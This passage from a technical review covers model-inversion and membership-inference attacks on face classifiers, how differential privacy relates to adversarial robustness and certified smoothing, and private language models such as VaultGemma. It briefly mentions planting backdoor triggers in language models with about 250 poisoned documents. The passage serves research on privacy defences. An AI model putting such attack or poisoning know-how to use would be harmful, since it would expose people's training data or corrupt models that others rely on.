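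Some of these gains came from improving a weak attack rather than adapting it to a defence. Success against the undefended network also rose. The newer attack, unmodified, succeeded against BiDO 93.5% of the time, more often than any version of the Plug-and-Play Attack. When Smith and colleagues made the same two changes to the newer attack, its success rate rose for only 3 of 13 networks. One was NegLS, where it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%, so the conclusion about that defence holds for both attacks.

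### Whether a face counts as recognised

With the ordinary evaluator, adversarial training seems to protect faces. The standard attack succeeded 43.0% of the time against the adversarially trained network, compared with 82.3% against the undefended network. With the robust evaluator, the same images give the opposite result, with success rates of 90.1% for the adversarially trained network and 46.3% for the undefended one.

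Smith and colleagues suggest that the ordinary evaluator relies partly on faint patterns and overlooks visible features in images reconstructed from robust networks. The robust evaluator may have the opposite bias. It was trained much like the robust networks under attack, and it may recognise their images for reasons that wouldn't help a person. It is also slightly less accurate on real photographs (93.3% versus 96.9%). The researchers treat neither evaluator as correct.

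Under the strongest attack, the undefended network produced the closest matches by FaceNet distance, at 0.712 compared with 0.829 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. This agrees with the ordinary evaluator but doesn't settle which network is easier to invert. A better test would be to ask people who know the celebrities to name the face in each image. For face data, only one of the two evaluators so far supports the claim by Mejia and colleagues that robust networks are easier to invert.

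### How well robustness predicts leakage

Smith and colleagues also tested whether the earlier formula works for methods that weren't used to fit it, including NegLS, Trap-MID, MixUp and adversarial training. The original formula did poorly on these 32 networks, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. With the adapted attacks and the robust evaluator, the pseudo-R² rose to 0.740.

About two thirds of that improvement came from refitting the formula, rather than from either change. The refit used 16 networks that either had no defence or used BiDO, MID or TL-DMI. With the standard attack and the ordinary evaluator, it raised the pseudo-R² to 0.598. From there, adapting the attacks alone raised it to 0.655, using the robust evaluator alone raised it to 0.701, and doing both raised it to 0.740. Even then, the typical error was about 16 percentage points, too large for a developer to rely on the formula instead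 of running an attack.

Two networks in the study, TL-DMI and Trap-MID, had almost the same robust accuracy. At the smallest budget it was 83.6% and 85.6% respectively, and at the other two small budgets it was zero for both. But the strongest attack succeeded 45.9% of the time against TL-DMI and 87.3% against Trap-MID. The gap was also large when measured with the robust evaluator, at 33.8% compared with 65.5%. One likely reason is that Trap-MID's hidden trigger makes the classifier easy to fool without removing what it has learned about faces. If so, low robustness protects faces only when the classifier has stopped relying on visible features.

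The general pattern has a plausible mechanism. The generator can change an image only in ways that keep it a face, so the attacker can use only the part of the classifier's gradient that points in those directions. In robust networks, the gradient visibly traces the eyes, nose and mouth. However, when Smith and colleagues used a measure of this alignment to predict leakage, it did much worse than robust accuracy, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085 on the 32 networks. They point out that the measure depends on the path a particular attack takes, but the mechanism still lacks strong direct support.

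Both 2026 studies come from the same three people, and the second reuses many of the networks trained for the first, so it isn't an independent replication. Nearly all of the evidence concerns networks that classify celebrity faces, with one class per person, and attackers who have the networks' weights and a good face generator. A classifier that sorts X-rays by disease doesn't have a separate class for each patient, so the same attack would recover at most what the disease typically looks like.

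### When inversion fails but membership leaks

The network with shuffled labels resisted inversion, but it would be extremely easy to attack with membership inference. An attacker who knew the label assigned to each photograph could use the gap attack, which classifies a photograph as a member of the training set whenever the network predicts its assigned label. The attack would correctly identify 99.6% of members and wrongly flag about 0.1% of other photographs, since those are the network's training and test accuracies.

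The comparison below uses accuracies, in percent, from Torp and colleagues. The attacker's advantage is calculated as training accuracy minus test accuracy, not measured by running an attack.

| Labels in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calculated membership advantage | FaceNet distance after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 95.8 | 4.2 | 0.768 |
| Shuffled | 99.6 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 1.249 |

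Inversion exposes people's faces from the network trained with correct labels, but this simple membership attack is not very effective against it. A stronger attack, such as LiRA, would probably do better. With shuffled labels, inversion recovers no likeness, while the simple attack is almost perfect if the attacker knows the assigned labels. An attacker who knew only a person's real name would need other clues, such as unusually high confidence in the network's predictions.

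Membership inference requires a trace of one particular photograph in the classifier, while inversion requires the features that a person's photographs share. A classifier can learn those shared features from many photographs without depending much on any one of them.

Membership leakage is also less consistently related to robustness. Two of the robust networks in the study by Song and colleagues leaked less than the ordinary one, and Hayes proved that robustness can either increase or decrease leakage.

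A defence against inversion therefore needs a separate test for membership leakage. Anti-adversarial training, for example, hides what a person's photographs have in common, but a network trained this way could still memorize a single mislabelled photograph. Such photographs were among the most exposed in ordinary networks, and each would contribute very little to the face an inversion attack recovers.

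## How differential privacy relates to robustness

Adversarial training makes a network fit each training example and its neighbours more closely, which can make it easier to infer whether an example was in the training set. Differentially private training limits how much the network can learn from any one example. This protects the example's privacy, but it might leave the network more vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

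### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD, the standard private method, draws each batch at random and computes every example's gradient separately. It then clips each gradient g to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If C is 1, a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is, while a gradient of length 50 from a mislabelled photograph shrinks to length 1. Adding or removing one example can now change the sum of the batch's gradients by at most C.

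Next, the algorithm adds noise to that sum:

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

The noise for each weight is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. In a large batch, gradients that agree add up while the amount of noise stays the same, so private training works best with very large batches.

The last step is to bound the total privacy loss, since every update reveals a little about the examples behind it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes how the standard analysis bounds what one round can reveal and then combines the bounds across rounds. Adding up the ε of each round is valid but gives a weaker guarantee than necessary. For example, 100,000 rounds at ε = 0.001 each would give ε = 100. Better accounting methods use the fact that the noise differs from round to round, so for a fixed guarantee, its standard deviation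 has to grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. They also take into account that an attacker doesn't know which batches contained the record.

### What the guarantee allows an attacker

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of all trained models that would make the attacker say "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with the record gives a model in S. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training without it does. The defining inequality then becomes

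TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ is negligible, the attacker can detect the record at most 0.27% of the time at ε = 1, 0.74% at ε = 2, 2.0% at ε = 3 and 14.8% at ε = 5. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit. The inequality also holds with the two training sets exchanged, but at ε = 8 that version still allows detection up to 99.97% of the time.

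A privacy guarantee can be too weak to rule out a perfect attack even when no such attack exists. DP-SGD with ε above 3,000 still leaked much less than the other defences Aerni and colleagues tested. One reason is that ε has to be calculated for the worst case in every round of training.

Consider 100 rounds with σ = 1, all of which use the same record. The attacker sees every update, knows all the other records, and can subtract their contributions. Suppose the record's gradient always points in the same known direction and has length aC, where a is between 0 and 1. Along that direction, the record adds 100aC to the sum of the updates before division by the batch size. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only 10C, because random draws partly cancel. The record therefore shifts the sum by 10a standard deviations, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attacker's true-positive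 rate is

Φ(10a − 3.09)

where Φ again converts a bell-curve value into a probability. If the gradient has the full length C in every round, a is 1 and the attack almost always succeeds. If the gradient is a tenth as long, the attack succeeds 1.8% of the time. The accounting can't rely on the gradient being short, so it reports the same ε in both cases, about 92 for a δ of one in 100,000.

Gradients often become small once the network has learned a record, and most attackers see only the finished network. Clipping helps even with very little noise, because it prevents one unusual photograph from dominating an update. But a record that stays hard to learn could keep producing large gradients, and an attacker who watched the training might then do far better than current tests suggest.

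### The same inequality for nearby inputs

The inequality that defines differential privacy can also prove that a classifier's prediction won't change between two similar photographs. The photographs take the place of the two neighbouring training sets, and the random algorithm adds noise to a photograph and classifies the result. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (2019) discusses this connection and applies tools from privacy to image classification.

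Let p_A be the probability that the noisy version of x gets its most likely label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. If the inequality holds for every x' within the allowed distance, the probability of A can't fall below (p_A − δ)/e^ε, and the probability of B can't rise above e^ε p_B + δ. Label A therefore stays ahead as long as

p_A > e^(2ε) × p_B + (1 + e^ε) × δ

Suppose p_A is 0.80, p_B is 0.10, ε is 1 and δ is negligible. The worst allowed alteration could lower p_A to 0.294 and raise p_B to 0.272, so A still has the higher probability. No attack within the allowed distance can therefore change the most likely label, and this guarantee is called a certificate of robustness.

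The resulting method is called randomized smoothing. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, credit work from 2019 by Lecuyer and colleagues, among others, and give a stronger result that Cohen and colleagues proved the same year for bell-curve noise. The most likely label can't change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the image, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes.

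For example, take a CIFAR-10 image with brightness from 0 to 1, and let σ be 0.25, p_A 0.90 and p_B 0.05. Then

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.37

An attacker may change one of the 3,072 values by 0.37 (93 of the usual 255 brightness steps) or all of them by about 1.7 steps each. A change of 8 steps to every value has a length of 1.74, nearly five times the certified radius. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

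The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and not the network on its own. The developer estimates p_A and p_B from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A certified label may also be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images correctly classified and certified at a given radius.

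Neither differential privacy nor robustness implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its training data and always outputs the same network is perfectly private, but that network may have an adversarial example next to every photograph. Conversely, a classifier could memorize a mislabelled photograph and give its wrong label to every input within a wide radius. Its prediction on that photograph would be certifiably robust, but would let an observer infer that the photograph was in the training set.

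### Protection against corrupted training data

Differential privacy is more closely related to another kind of robustness, the ability to give a good answer when someone has corrupted part of the training data. If δ is 0, changing k records can make any outcome at most e^(kε) times as likely. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a harmful outcome has a 1% chance with clean data. An attacker who changes ten records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. The guarantee weakens quickly as k and ε grow. Attackers have planted a trigger in language models with roughly 250 poisoned documents. At ε = 2, that many documents would give a factor of at least e^500, so the guarantee would be useless against them.

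Deriving privacy from robustness takes more work than the reverse. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Robustness guarantees usually assume that the uncorrupted data comes from a certain kind of distribution, while privacy has to hold for any data. Privacy also requires that ordinary records, not just outliers, have little influence. For example, the median income of 1,001 people is robust because one absurd entry hardly moves it, but publishing the median reveals one person's exact income.

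A robust estimator can be made private by choosing the answer at random. For each possible answer m on a fixed list, let T(m) be the number of records someone would have to change to make m the median. The algorithm then picks m with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε × T(m) / 2)

Changing one person's record changes each T(m) by at most 1. Each term therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), as does the sum of all the terms, so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an answer that would require changing 40 records is only about two billionths as likely as the true median, so the result is usually accurate. The same method fails for the mean, because changing one record can move the mean almost anywhere. T(m) is then at most 1 for every answer, so all answers are almost equally likely.

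Dwork and Lei drew attention to the link between private and robust statistics in 2009. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) gave a general way to convert robust estimators into private ones, with the best possible tradeoffs for many problems with many variables. The conversion runs in a reasonable time only in some important special cases. The resulting estimators also tolerate a nearly optimal share of corrupted data. Asi and colleagues published a related conversion in 2023. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the result of Hopkins and colleagues to properties of the data set itself, such as the mean of its records.

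These theorems concern quantities such as means and covariances, so they don't show that a differentially private image network resists altered photographs, or that an adversarially trained network protects its training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), however, uses differential privacy to give guarantees that cover corrupted training data and altered inputs together.

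### Whether private networks are easier to fool

In early experiments, private networks were usually more fragile than ordinary ones. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained two networks of the same design on handwritten digits, one of them with DP-SGD at an ε below 5. On unaltered digits, the private network was 96.5% accurate and the ordinary one 99.1%. When projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one, widening the gap from 2.6 points to about 20.

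The private network also did much worse on unattacked digits that looked different from the training digits. Changing the brightness cut its accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary network still scored 96.7%. So at least part of the weakness wasn't specific to adversarial examples.

With a large clipping bound, however, some private networks seemed more robust than the ordinary one. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, suspected that DP-SGD had only made the gradients less useful to the attack. In one of their networks, when high noise was combined with a large clipping bound, projected gradient descent stopped making progress after about ten steps, short of 100% success. In a second design, every private version, including those with the same settings, was easier to attack than the ordinary one. They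 recommend also testing private networks with attacks that don't use gradients, as researchers do for other defences. Like most of the experiments by Tursynbek and colleagues, theirs used only handwritten digits.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) attribute the fragility to training noise, which leaves random errors in the weights. An attacker can make these errors add up, as with the errors that come from too little training data. In the earlier example of a linear cat classifier, training noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per weight would let an attacker lower the score by about 2.25 instead of 1.93, although the average score on an ordinary cat would stay the same.

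For simple two-layer networks, Xu and Chen prove an upper bound on the adversarial loss that rises with the noise. This doesn't prove that the loss itself rises, and in their small experiment on artificial data, the loss rose for only some groups of inputs.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier researchers used the wrong training settings. The clipping bound and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, don't affect the privacy guarantee, so a developer can choose them freely. Bu and Zhang took an image network already trained on public images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They chose the settings either for ordinary accuracy or for robustness at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The private networks all had ε = 2. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

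| Last layer trained with | Settings chosen for | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Accuracy | 92.87 | 33.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary training | Accuracy | 94.55 | 59.56 | 15.99 | 0.00 |
| DP-SGD | Robustness | 89.69 | 81.05 | 68.85 | 39.63 |
| Ordinary training | Robustness | 94.29 | 79.79 | 53.56 | 8.14 |
| DP-SGD, adversarial | Robustness | 90.46 | 83.83 | 75.56 | 53.61 |
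| Adversarial training | Robustness | 93.42 | 89.07 | 83.07 | 66.99 |

The private network was less robust than the ordinary one when its settings were chosen for accuracy, as in the earlier studies, but more robust at every perturbation budget when they were chosen for robustness. At a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 0.16% with the first settings and 68.85% with the second, although the privacy guarantee was the same (ε = 2). When both networks had adversarial training, the private one was less robust at every budget.

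Bu and Zhang attribute the robustness benefit of private training to clipping. In their mathematical example, one of two classes is more spread out, so its examples are harder to classify and have larger gradients. In ordinary training, these examples move the decision boundary to where average accuracy is highest. Clipping gives every example equal influence, so the boundary can settle where it better withstands attacks. Clipping without noise had a similar effect in their tests, which suggests that developers could get this benefit without private training.

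The robust results don't show the clearest signs of misleading gradients. Attacks with many small steps worked slightly better than attacks with one large step, and the private network's accuracy fell to 1.2% when the attack budget rose to 16/255. But all the reported attacks used gradients.

The result may also depend on training only the last layer. When Bu and Zhang trained every layer of two networks on photographs of celebrities, neither private nor ordinary training gave much protection. Under attacks of size 2/255, one network had 1.26% accuracy with private training at ε = 2 and 1.19% with ordinary training. They hadn't carefully tuned the settings for robustness in this experiment, so better settings might have helped.

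### Training for both guarantees

Adversarial training is hard to combine with DP-SGD because it uses altered copies of each photograph. If each copy counts as a separate training example, the guarantee for the photograph weakens with every copy. Wu and colleagues avoid this in DP-CERT by averaging the gradients of all copies of a photograph, including the original, and then clipping the average. The photograph's total influence is still at most C, so the guarantee stays the same however many copies the algorithm makes, even if they are adversarial. DP-SGD therefore limits the extra leakage that robust training can cause, provided that ε is small enough.

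After training, the developer can apply randomized smoothing without weakening the privacy guarantee, because smoothing only processes the output of a private algorithm. In the test below, Wu and colleagues took a network already trained on public images and adapted it to CIFAR-10. The private versions had ε = 3. The certificates for all the networks used smoothing with σ = 0.25, while ordinary accuracy was measured without smoothing. The figures are percentages.

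| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.79 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD | 89.74 | 3.3 |
| DP-CERT with random noise | 87.61 | 41.8 |
| DP-CERT with adversarial copies | 87.89 | 44.3 |

Providing both guarantees lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 points, mostly because of private training. Certified accuracy rose a great deal, but the network still had no certificate, or had a wrong label, for more than half of the test images. The comparison lacks a non-private network trained on noisy images, which would show how much private training lowers certified accuracy. Adversarial copies helped only slightly more than random noise, and Wu and colleagues recommend noise because it takes much less computation.

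On handwritten digits, providing both guarantees reduces accuracy less. DP-CERT with random noise matched DP-SGD's ordinary accuracy of 98.1% and raised certified accuracy from 88.3% to 95.7%. Ordinary training reached a certified accuracy of 83.6%, lower than DP-SGD alone, so private training doesn't always make a network harder to certify.

The average again hides differences between inputs. Wu and colleagues measured how sharply the loss changed around each test digit. For most digits, the private network's loss changed less than the ordinary network's, but for some it changed very sharply, which can make them easy to attack. They think clipping causes this by reducing the influence of rare and difficult examples, so the network never learns them well. Unusual records are also often the most exposed in ordinary training. People with such records gain the most privacy from DP-SGD, but the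 resulting model may work worst for them.

### Private language models

Developers can apply DP-SGD to a language model's whole training or only to fine-tuning, the last stage, in which they adapt an existing model to new data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a code-completion model on private code. If developers use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the privacy guarantee covers only the new data, and the model can still reveal anything it memorized earlier.

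Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained this way, and researchers were still using it as the example of private pretraining in September 2026. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10^(−10). Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 pieces of text on average. The noise added to the sum of their gradients had a standard deviation of 0.61C per weight, which dividing by the batch size reduced to about a millionth of C.

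The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect one sequence at most 0.74% of the time. But the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each repetition counts as a separate sequence. For seven copies, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which places almost no limit on detection at that false-positive rate. Google included documents from most sources fewer than three times. Long documents also span several sequences, and a person's details may appear in many documents.

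Google ran the standard test for memorized text on a differentially private model, using about a million training passages. The model produced no exact or near copies, whereas all of Google's non-private Gemma models had reproduced some passages. For passages chosen this way, the true rate of memorization is therefore probably below about 3 in a million.

The loss of quality is large. The table gives percentage scores on four standard tests. ARC-E consists of easy school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a description, SIQA covers everyday social situations, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

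| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.78 | 39.09 | 46.16 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.34 | 61.04 | 49.28 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.10 | 47.91 | – | 6.00 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. On the HellaSwag benchmark, it did worse than GPT-2, from 2019. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older design and training data of Gemma 2.

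Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included articles on AI and science that didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. The privacy guarantee applied to individual sequences of 512 tokens. They asked the model to write articles on those topics, and an automated judge compared each claim with the real article. The table shows the average percentage of supported claims.

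| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, not private | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning gave no measurable improvement on the AI topics. The formal privacy guarantee at ε = 8 or ε = 16 does not usefully limit membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Private training at these settings might still resist known attacks, but it had already lost most of the factual benefit of fine-tuning.

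The automated judge often disagreed with people, so the researchers also had five graduate students check claims from 30 of the AI topics. Among articles the judge scored at 50% or more, the students found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's claims at ε = 16.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, did not reveal this problem. It measures how poorly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. On the science topics, the private model at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one, even though it made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more of the possible next tokens, including wrong ones.

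Differential privacy limits what a model learns from a single sequence, so a private model might be expected to learn common facts but not rare ones. In these experiments, a private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and under stricter privacy settings it didn't learn the fact even at the highest number of repetitions tested. The model often made up something false instead of leaving out a fact it hadn't learned.
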